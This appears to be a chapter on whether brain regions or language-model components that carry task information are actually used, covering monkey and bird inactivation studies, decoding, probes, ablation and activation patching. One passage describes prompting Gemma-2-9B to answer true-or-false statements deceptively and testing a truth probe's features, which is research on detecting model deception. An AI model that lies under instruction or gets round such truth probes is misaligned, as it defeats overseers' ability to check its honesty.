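A better list of mental functions would help researchers say what a region might be doing during a task, but not whether the task depends on the region. Some of the clearest evidence on whether it does comes from experiments in which researchers record from individual neurons while a monkey makes decisions, then silence the same patch of cortex to see whether the decisions get worse.

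### Neurons that follow a decision

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) had two monkeys watch a moving pattern for about a second, judge its overall direction, and report the judgement by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from 157 neurons in the visual area MT and 200 in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal lobe. When one of the targets was in the part of the visual field that an LIP neuron responds to, the neuron's firing rate gradually rose or fell as the monkey watched. The rate changed faster when the motion was stronger, as a running total of the evidence would.

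The firing of LIP neurons was also closely related to what the monkey chose. Katz and colleagues measured this by choice probability, which compares trials with identical stimuli, so that differences in the picture can't explain the result. Let $r_1$ be a neuron's firing rate on a random trial that ended in the choice the neuron favours, and $r_2$ its rate on a random trial that ended in the other choice. Then

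$$\text{choice probability} = P(r_1 > r_2)$$

A value of 0.5 means the firing is unrelated to the choice, and 1 means it predicts the choice perfectly. The average was much higher in LIP than in MT, so anyone with only the recordings would probably have judged LIP more important for the decision.

Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that silences nearby neurons, and measured how sensitive the monkeys still were to the direction of motion.

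| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Fall in sensitivity | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

The drug did work in LIP. Recordings next to the injection showed that the neurons had gone quiet, and when the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often than before. Katz and colleagues concluded that the decision-related signals in LIP do not appear to be critical for judging motion.

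### Did other areas take over?

Perhaps LIP normally contributes to the decision, but other areas can take over when it is inactive. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of such compensation and found no recovery within sessions or from one session to the next. In six more sessions, they put both targets on the affected side to make it hard for the other hemisphere to compensate, and again saw no clear change.

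Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, did find compensation. They mapped how far the relevant neurons extended in each of four monkeys, then silenced about one and a half times as much cortex as Katz and colleagues had. In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often, which led to more errors. This bias faded and had almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. An experiment that silenced fewer neurons and averaged over whole sessions could easily have missed the bias.

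Jeurissen and colleagues also suspected that the pattern Katz and colleagues used was so easy to see that the monkeys had little need to add up evidence over time. This seems less likely to be the whole explanation, because Katz and colleagues also found no impairment with the moving dots used in earlier studies.

So silencing LIP can change a monkey's decisions, at least for a while. It is less clear that the monkey depends on LIP to add up the evidence. The main effect was a bias against one side, and changes in sensitivity were inconsistent across monkeys. We would expect a bias if LIP helped to choose where to look, which would also explain the result with free choices. But Jeurissen and colleagues point out that they silenced LIP in only one hemisphere, and that the other LIP represents the evidence for both options. Silencing one side might therefore produce only a bias even if LIP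 did add up the evidence.

### An active hippocampus in a task that survives without it

The same question arises in eyeblink conditioning, a simple form of learning. In the delay version, a tone comes on and an air puff hits the animal's eye before the tone ends. After enough pairings, the animal blinks at the tone, before the puff arrives. *Hippocampal Non-Theta-Contingent Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* places the essential circuit in the cerebellum. Damage to one of its nuclei prevents the learning and abolishes blinks already learned, but the animal still blinks at the puff. The hippocampus isn't essential. According to *A Longer Interstimulus Interval Yields Better Learning in Adults and Young Adolescents*, animals can learn to blink at the tone even without a telencephalon, which includes the hippocampus and the whole cerebral cortex.

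Yet the firing of neurons in the hippocampus closely tracks the learning. *The little brain and the seahorse*, a review of how the cerebellum and hippocampus interact, describes an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which these neurons at first fired more around the time of the puff. As training went on, the extra firing shifted earlier, into the tone, in parallel with the blink. Damage to the cerebellum's output nuclei almost abolished the hippocampal response to the tone. This firing therefore seems to depend on the cerebellum, even though the blink can be learned without the hippocampus.

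Animals do need the hippocampus for the trace version of eyeblink conditioning, where a silent gap separates the tone from the puff. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2013), in *Reevaluating the Role of the Hippocampus in Delay Eyeblink Conditioning*, found that guinea pigs may need it in the delay version too. With a loud tone, damaging or silencing the hippocampus caused no significant impairment. With a soft tone, damage slowed the learning, and silencing with muscimol suppressed both the learning and the blinks. A researcher who tested only loud tones would have wrongly concluded that delay conditioning never needs the hippocampus. Animals can learn without the hippocampus when the tone is loud, but whether they use its activity when it is intact is still an open question.

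### Where unused activity comes from

A region can become more active in a task without contributing to it for several reasons.

- The activity may be a downstream echo, meaning that the region receives a copy of a result that another region has produced. The hippocampal response to a loud tone may be an example.
- It may be feedback. A sensory area can receive signals from the areas that make the decision, so its firing predicts the choice without having influenced it. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* warns that choice probabilities can arise in this way.
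- The region may be preparing a step that the task doesn't need. Someone who has to decide whether the dog in a picture is bigger than a shoebox may also retrieve the word "dog", even though nobody asked for it.
- The activity may be inhibition. Neurons that suppress their neighbours use energy as well, so a region can use more energy while sending less to the rest of the brain.
- It may belong to something that merely accompanies the task, such as being more alert or worrying about mistakes.

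Timing can rule some of these in or out. Activity that starts after the monkey has decided can't have influenced the decision. Electrodes are fast enough to show this, but a scanner usually isn't. Silencing neurons can also help identify feedback. For *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, researchers recorded slower electrical signals in MT and another visual area, V4, before and after they silenced the local neurons. If such a signal still predicts the choice when the local neurons are quiet, it presumably comes from elsewhere.

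### What a classifier can find

Activity that only reflects processing elsewhere can still carry information. In the eyeblink experiment, a researcher could predict fairly well from hippocampal firing when the animal would blink. Finding information in a region is more specific than finding extra activity, but it is therefore not enough to show that the brain uses the information there.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain how researchers use a classifier to look for information. Researchers might, for example, use one to find out whether the primary visual cortex, V1, distinguishes two striped patterns tilted in different directions.

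1. They scan a person looking at each pattern many times, and record the responses of $N$ voxels on each trial as a list of numbers $x$.
2. They set some trials aside. With the rest, a computer finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for one pattern and negative for the other, as often as possible.
3. They apply the same weights to the trials they set aside, and count how often the sign is right.
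4. They repeat this with other trials set aside, and average the results.

If the average is reliably above 50%, the tilt is decodable. As with a localiser, testing on separate data guards against mistaking noise for a real difference.

Many researchers conclude that the region represents whatever they can decode from it. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the decoder's dictum and think it is false, because a classifier will use any difference between the conditions. V1 does represent tilt, in columns of cells at most about two millimetres wide. But a typical voxel is wider than that, so it is hard to see how a classifier could read the columns directly. It may instead rely on slight imbalances in which columns each voxel includes, a large-scale bias across V1, or responses to the edges of the patterns, and the brain may use none of these.

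Decoding accuracy can also rank regions in the wrong order. Classifiers decode the direction of motion better from V1 than from MT, even though most neurons in MT signal direction and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion.

### Information that predicts behaviour

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tried to narrow decodable information down to the part that the brain could be using. A classifier divides the possible activity patterns with a boundary, where $w \cdot x + b = 0$. The distance of a pattern from the boundary is

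$$d = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

If the brain uses a similar boundary to decide whether something is an animal, objects whose patterns lie closer to the boundary should be more ambiguous and take longer to classify.

To test this, Grootswagers and colleagues used two existing sets of scans, each from 15 people, who viewed 92 objects in one experiment and 118 in the other. Groups of 50 other people sorted the same pictures online as fast as they could. At every voxel, the researchers trained a classifier on activity in the surrounding patch. They tested first whether the classifier could tell the categories apart, and then whether an object's distance from the classifier's boundary predicted how quickly people sorted it.

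| Distinction | Voxels where decodable | Voxels where distance predicts speed |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first experiment | 11,745 | 6,410 |
| Animate or inanimate, second experiment | 8,824 | 2,015 |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |

The last column counts voxels for one side of each distinction, such as animate objects or faces. There were no voxels for inanimate objects or bodies.

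These counts probably exaggerate the difference. The reaction-time test uses a few dozen pictures at most, so it can easily miss a real relation, and a voxel that fails it may still matter. Passing the test doesn't prove that a voxel is used either, and Grootswagers and colleagues say the method does not imply a causal link. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, point out that earlier studies had not controlled for features such as shape. If animals tend to have similar outlines, distance might predict speed because of the outline.

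*Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior* is a more recent study that applies the method to scenes. It states as an assumption that a correlation with reaction times shows relevance for behaviour. The results from LIP show why that caution is needed.

### Probes in language models

A probe is a classifier that interpretability researchers train on a model's activations. The procedure is the same as with voxels, except that $x$ is now a list of activations. Training the probe doesn't change the model. A probe might learn, for example, to tell from the activations at each word whether the word is a noun.

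Probes have much the same weaknesses as classifiers in brain research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that a probe for parts of speech may instead rely on how common a word is, since the two are correlated. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from other information in the activations. *Pareto Probing* (2020) therefore recommends judging probes by their complexity as well as their accuracy. It also describes John Hewitt and Percy Liang's 2019 control, which compares a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on an artificial version.

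A simple probe that passes such controls can still find information that doesn't help the model do its task. Two studies of older models showed this. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose the right answer. Others saw the same number of ordinary examples. The researchers then trained probes to recover tense from each network's representations of new sentences in both tenses. For one type of network, the probes were right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing.

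Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead and trained on the full data, accuracy for the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. So a model can pick up information that its current task doesn't require, or keep it from earlier training.

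### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went a step further and deleted the information to see whether the model missed it. They studied BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from their context. First they trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech. For a probe with a single direction $w$, they would then remove that direction from each activation vector $h$:

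$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
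|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probes could detect parts of speech and the starts of phrases about equally easily, but of the two, only removing parts of speech harmed word prediction. The results for grammatical relations are harder to interpret, because removing them meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions harmed prediction nearly as much.

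Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the model (p = 0.87). They tested only six properties, though, so they could have detected only a very strong correlation. The result for phrases is better evidence, but it applies to the end of the model, and BERT may already have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers. It also comes from sentences that included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing the boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point.

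### Tests of use since 2025

More recent studies routinely combine probes with interventions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in a picture. This kind of model splits the picture into patches, treats each one as a token, and computes its answer from one extra token. In the last layers, a probe could recover the count from a patch containing a shape more than 90% of the time, but changing the activations there did not change the answer, presumably because the extra token had already collected the information needed for it.

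In the middle layers, by contrast, probes recovered the count from the shapes' patches much less accurately. But when Huang and Chang took the activation for one shape from a picture with two shapes and patched it into a picture with that shape alone, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. A low probe score therefore doesn't show that a part is unimportant. The part may hold information in a form that a simple probe can't read, or supply something that later layers need to compute the count.

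Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, chose a task in which they knew what the model had to track. They trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "([{}])", where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could recover how many brackets were open at each point. Yet in the harder versions of the task, removing the directions the probes used did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random connection.

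Further tests by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the attention head uses the removed directions to help determine where it attends, so their conclusion that the model encodes the number of open brackets without using it is slightly too strong. It's safer to say that the model can perform the task without those directions, as a monkey may be able to without LIP.

A probe can also mix features that the model uses with features that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, to classify statements as true or false. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, and ranked the features in two ways, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer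 was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

Ablating features that were on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number ablated. Ablating an equal number that were only on the probe's list changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The small effect of the features only on the probe's list is the more useful finding, since they make up most of what the probe reads, whereas the shared features were chosen for their influence on the answer. Ablating the shared features also didn't make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True".

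Sometimes a model fails to use information that it needs. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe's output with the model's own answer to the same question about which of two things causes the other. The probe could recover the direction of cause and effect from activations even where the model's "yes" or "no" didn't express it. In these cases, the probe's results would overstate what the model can do.

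Negative results from interventions also need careful interpretation. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that changing a single direction affected spatial reasoning in one model, Chameleon-7B. A probe also found spatial information in another model, BAGEL, but removing one or sixteen directions did not specifically harm spatial reasoning. The paper's explanation is that BAGEL's spatial information is entangled with its general abilities, so removing that information would also damage those abilities.

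Probes are still useful for deciding where to intervene, because running one at every layer takes much less compute than intervening at every layer. But a researcher who intervened only where a probe did well would have missed the middle layers of Huang and Chang's model. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar result in language models. Adding certain directions to the activations makes a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, even when the answer does not show up in the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into word predictions.

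## Does disabling a part show what it does?

To find out whether a system uses a part, researchers usually interfere with that part. If a bird sings badly while a researcher silences a region of its brain, the region mattered to the song in some way. But the bad song doesn't show what the region was doing, and a bird that still sings well may have been using the region before the researcher silenced it.

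### What each kind of interference tests

Neuroscientists can permanently destroy a brain region (a lesion), silence it temporarily, or stimulate it with electric current or light. Interpretability researchers can ablate a model component or patch in its activation from another input.

| Intervention | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Lesion | Whether the animal can do the task without the region, once the rest of the brain has adjusted |
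| Temporary silencing | Whether the animal can do the task without the region straight away |
| Stimulation | Whether extra activity in the region is enough to cause or disturb a behaviour |
| Ablation | How much the output on this input depends on the part having its actual value rather than the replacement |
| Patching | Whether the difference between the part's values on two inputs is enough to change the output |

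Lesions and silencing test whether a part is necessary, and stimulation tests whether activity there is sufficient. A part can be sufficient without being necessary. *Methods matter*, a guide to these techniques in animals, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, two regions that control quick eye movements. Stimulating either region makes the eyes jump. Destroying one impairs these movements only temporarily, but destroying both causes a lasting impairment.

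Patching can test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, depending on the direction of the patch. Suppose a model answers correctly only if heads A and B both carry the right information. Patching a good value for A into a run where both are wrong changes nothing, because B is still wrong. Patching a bad value for A into a good run spoils the answer. If either head is enough by itself, the good value restores the answer and the bad value changes nothing. A researcher who patched in only one direction would call A unimportant in one of these models, although A carries the same information in both.

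### Double dissociations and Donkey Kong

If damage to one region impairs speaking but not understanding, the region may be specific to speech, or speaking may be harder and suffer first from any damage. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to a second region impairs understanding but spares speech, because difficulty alone can't explain both patterns. For example, patients like Broca's lost their speech, whereas Carl Wernicke's patients spoke fluently but in a jumble and could not understand speech.

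A double dissociation is good evidence that two tasks depend on partly different things, but it doesn't show what those things are. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesioning on a system that engineers understand completely, a simulation of the chip used in the Apple I and the Atari games console. They had the chip start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first picture of each game.

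Lesioning any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and lesioning any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were each necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more transistor than the chip has.) A transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong and another necessary only for Space Invaders form a perfect double dissociation, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the first is specialised for Donkey Kong.

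The chip has no transistors dedicated to a particular game. Its transistors make up simple circuits, such as ones that add binary digits, which any program can use. For example, a transistor that carries a 1 into the seventh digit matters only to programs that need that carry. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games to need it while starting up, the lesion will look specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording expect that such results would not generalise to other games.

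This comparison is a little unfair to neuroscience. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ mostly in the program in the cartridge, so nobody could have found the difference by damaging the chip. Brains have no such clean division between program and processor. Larger lesions can also be more informative. In the 2014 parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. The few with display faults all have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how it produces a picture.

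### A song that comes back

Adult zebra finches sing a learned song with little variation. A region called HVC controls its timing, and a neighbouring region, Nif, sends input to HVC. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) silenced Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, using muscimol, the drug from the LIP experiments. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but the song had lost its structure and resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults with no HVC. When the researchers instead destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds started singing again two days later, and their songs were much as before.

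Silencing Nif suggests that it helps to produce the song, but destroying it suggests that it doesn't. The usual explanation is that animals relearn the skill after a lesion, using other regions. But these birds had not sung in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the song through practice. Otchy and colleagues argue that HVC can produce the song without Nif, but that suddenly losing Nif's input disrupts HVC until it adjusts.

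A brain region can have a permissive or an instructive role in a behaviour. It is permissive if another region currently needs its input but gets no essential information from it. It is instructive if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Silencing the region would disturb the behaviour in either case.

They found the same mismatch in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex with muscimol badly disrupted the presses, and so did stimulating it with light too weak to cause visible movement in a resting rat. Yet rats with a destroyed motor cortex performed normally when tested five to ten days after the lesion. One rat failed under muscimol and then recovered its old movements after the lesion. Stimulation therefore has the same problem as silencing, because it also suddenly changes the input to other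 regions.

Lesions are not always a better guide than activity, because they can hide a region's contribution if other regions take over. In the LIP experiments, adjustment began within a single session. The finches' lack of practice makes a takeover less likely, but doesn't rule one out.

### Backups and erasers

A lesion or an ablation that has no effect is just as hard to interpret. Mice that have to wait before making a movement hold the plan in the activity of their premotor cortex. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, silenced much of this activity in one hemisphere and found it robust. According to Hu and colleagues, the silencing displaced the activity, which quickly recovered once the silencing ended. After silencing in both hemispheres, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. Apparently each hemisphere can hold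 the plan and restore it in the other, so a researcher who silenced only one might wrongly have concluded that the plan doesn't depend on this cortex.

*The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports a similar pattern for two areas that control a mouse's front legs. Silencing both areas had a larger effect than silencing either one alone, even when the researchers used weaker light to silence both. The areas may do the same job all the time, or one may take over when the other fails.

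Language models also compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured the logit of the model's favoured answer, which is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. For each layer, they compared two quantities:

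- The direct effect is the change in the logit when the layer's output changes and everything else stays as it was.
- The total effect is the change when later layers are free to respond.

In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer's output might also break later layers. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late feed-forward networks, which normally reduce the favoured answer's logit, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablation would make a layer that directly added 2 to the logit appear to add only $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$.

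In discussions of the Hydra effect, the word "compensate" covers two different situations. McGrath and colleagues illustrate them with a toy system whose output is the sum of one part's contribution and a later part's response. The following version uses numbers and includes an idle part for comparison.

| | Intact: part + later part | After ablation | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part is idle | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 |
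| The later part is a backup | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 |
| The later part is an eraser | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

None of the three ablations changes the output. In the second row, the part normally produces the whole answer, while in the third it contributes something that never reaches the output. Recording the later part's response distinguishes the three cases, and these recordings are easy to make in a transformer.

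Rushing and Nanda extended this work to single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They reported that later components partly compensated for an ablated head, by an amount that varied between inputs. An average over many inputs can therefore hide a head's large effect on some of them. Some of the compensation may also come from rescaling. A transformer divides the residual stream by its overall size before making a prediction, so removing one large contribution usually increases the influence of the others.

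In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in models running normally, which suggests that the response of later layers is not just a result of disabling a part. They compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average was about −0.2. Even −0.1 would be extremely rare for random vectors with this many dimensions. On average, each layer in these families partly undid what the previous one had added. The effect did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

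Patrawala and colleagues then scaled a layer's output up and down. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the missing direction, mostly early in the model. Their analysis of the layers' responses suggests that a layer cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others. They think layers may produce several readings of a token, such as "hundred", "thousand" and "million" for part of a long number, and the next layer may remove the wrong ones. They haven't tested this. But if the next layer cancels a layer's output, ablating that output will have little effect, for the reason in the table's last row.

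Disabling several parts together can expose backups, as it did in the mice, but the number of combinations makes this difficult. LLaMA-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs, and testing pairs may not be enough because a head may have more than one backup.

### What to put in a part's place

Ablation also requires a replacement value, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a unit takes the value 12 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4 when it is singular, with both equally common. Suppose also that the model's logit for "are" exceeds its logit for "is" by $a - 8$, where $a$ is the unit's value. On a plural sentence, the model favours "are" by 4. The last column below gives the probability of "are" if the model can choose only "is" or "are".

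| Replacement on a plural sentence | Value | "Are" minus "is" | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | +4 | 98% |
| Zero | 0 | −8 | 0.03% |
| The unit's average | 8 | 0 | 50% |
| Value from a singular sentence | 4 | −4 | 2% |
| Value from another plural sentence | 12 | +4 | 98% |

Setting the unit to zero, which seems the natural way to switch it off, acts here as an exaggerated singular, so it would make the model more confident of the right answer on a singular sentence. Setting the unit to its average, 8, removes the information about grammatical number, at least in this example. But the unit never takes that value on real text, and a non-linear later layer could respond to it in ways unrelated to grammar.

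Replacing a unit's activation with its value on another input at least uses a value the unit really takes. But this only tests what differs between the two inputs, so patching from one plural sentence to another makes a unit that tracks grammatical number look useless. Drawing replacements from many inputs helps, but adds noise. McGrath and colleagues used 15 other prompts for each ablation. On average, this removed the ablated layer's direct effect, but individual results varied widely.

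The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure the output. In the table, replacing the unit's value with zero or with the singular value gives very different logits, but the probability of "are" is close to zero in both cases. Hu and colleagues note that real patching results can vary with both the measure and the way researchers corrupt the input. Researchers who report that "ablating the unit had a large effect" therefore need to say what replaced its value and how they measured the change.

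### Finding a fact and changing it

If researchers know which part of a model holds a fact, they might expect that part to be the best place to change the fact. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues relied on this expectation in 2022, when they introduced a form of patching called causal tracing.

1. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and recorded its activations.
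2. They ran it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", so that it no longer favoured "Seattle".
3. They repeated the noisy run, restored the recorded activation at one place, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" found that restoring the output of feed-forward networks in the middle layers was especially effective at recovering the correct answer, and concluded that these networks store the facts. The paper then describes editing the weights there to make the model give a different answer.

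In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows which layer is best to edit when changing a fact in a model. They traced individual facts and tried editing them at various layers. Tracing gave no useful guidance, and edits could succeed in layers where it had found little. In one variant of the editing task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

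This doesn't prove that causal tracing finds the wrong places, because tracing tests where restoring an activation brings back the answer, while editing tests where new weights can override it. In 2025, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch described a case in which edits at a supposedly special location worked well, but the best edits at random locations could work just as well. So a successful edit is weak evidence that a behaviour is located at the site of the edit.

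Phillip Guo and colleagues had reported more hopeful results in 2024. They distinguished methods that select parts of a model by their effect on the output from methods that look for a particular mechanism, in this case the one that looks up facts about a subject. Edits to the lookup mechanism held up better when the researchers rephrased the question, and were harder to reverse with further training. This suggests that localisation can help with editing if researchers first find out what the parts do.

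### From mattering to having a role

Hu and colleagues call the first kind of finding "causal relevance" and the second "causal role". A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. To establish its role, researchers need interventions for which rival accounts of the part predict different results.

Suppose ablating an attention head makes a model worse at choosing between "is" and "are". The head might carry the number of the subject or of the nearest noun. It might also be permissive, like Nif, and supply a steady input that later layers need. "The key to the cabinets" is a useful test phrase because its subject is singular and its nearest noun is plural.

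| Change to the head's output | If it carries the subject's number | If it carries the nearest noun's number | If it supplies a steady input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from "The keys to the cabinets" | Shift towards "are" | No change | No change |
| Patch from "The key to the cabinet" | No change | Shift towards "is" | No change |
| Set to zero | Verb choice changes | Verb choice changes | Many predictions get worse, including those unrelated to verbs |

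Unlike setting the head to zero, the two patches can separate the first two accounts. Researchers can also predict what should happen at the steps in between. If a later head uses the subject's number to choose the verb, its output should change along with the model's prediction. Compensation is less of a problem for this kind of test because researchers measure the immediate effects as well as the final answer.

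Otchy and colleagues did something similar for Nif. They simulated HVC as a chain of groups of neurons, each group setting off the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons failed to fire, so activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped early. As the simulated neurons became easier to excite, the chain recovered. The birds' songs also slowed down and broke off early after a lesion, then returned to normal over the following days, as we would expect if the same thing had happened in their brains.

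The researchers also recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. HVC's activity changed immediately, and it changed more in birds that lost more of Nif. By the third day, its pattern during song had returned to what it was before the damage. Other mechanisms could still be involved, but the claim predicts the song's tempo, where the song breaks off and when it recovers, and those predictions could easily have failed.

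Nif's role is permissive only in adult singing. Nif also supplies HVC with information about sounds, which young birds need to learn their song by imitation, so its role in learning is probably instructive.

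## Do units picked out by a task contrast matter to a language model?

Experiments on image classifiers in 2018 cast doubt on whether the units that respond most strongly to a task matter more than others. Those units are the obvious candidates when a researcher is deciding which part of a model to ablate.

### Selective units in image classifiers

Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind measured how strongly each unit in a classifier prefers one class of picture, such as zebras:

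$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to zebras scores 1. When Morcos and colleagues ablated units, a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how far the network's overall accuracy fell.

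Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied that same year that overall accuracy can hide a unit's importance. Suppose a network sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common classes, and ablating one unit lowers only its accuracy on zebras, from 90% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by just $50/1000 = 0.05$ percentage points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but found that it predicted the unit's importance to particular classes well.

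Both groups studied whatever selectivity training had produced. In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Morcos changed it directly by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

A positive $\alpha$ rewards selective units and a negative one penalises them. Increasing selectivity made networks less accurate. Reducing it raised one network's accuracy by about 2 points, and another network lost only about 2 points when its selectivity was close to zero.

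A classifier can work without selective units, but an ordinary classifier may still rely on the ones it has, because a network trained without them can learn another method during training.

### Ablating the language units

By Zhou's reasoning, the fair test of units selected for language is what happens to language when they are gone. AlKhamissi and colleagues ran this test on ten language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They first scored every unit with Welch's t-test, a version of the ratio that brain imagers calculate for each voxel:

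$$t_i = \frac{\bar a_{i,\text{sentences}} - \bar a_{i,\text{non-words}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{i,\text{sentences}}/240 + s^2_{i,\text{non-words}}/240}}$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the average size of unit $i$'s activation at the last token of each text, and $s_i^2$ is its variance across the 240 texts of each kind.

They then ablated between 0.125% and 1% of all units, starting with those that had the highest $t$. As a control, they ablated the same number of units drawn at random from the rest, and repeated the draw three times. They tested the damaged models on three sets of language tasks. SyntaxGym and BLiMP mainly test grammar, and GLUE tests broader understanding, such as whether a review is favourable. Averaging their published scores over the three sets and the ten models gives these figures:

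| Share of units ablated | Score without language units | Score without random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

This difference is large, and it appeared in all ten models, though its size varied widely. Removing 46 units from Gemma-2B lowered its score from 69.7 to 45.4. Removing 163 from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score only from 77.1 to 75.4, and removing 1,310 lowered it to 55.9. BLiMP asks which of two sentences is grammatical, so a model that guesses gets 50%, and Gemma-2B got 51.6% with 1% of its units removed.

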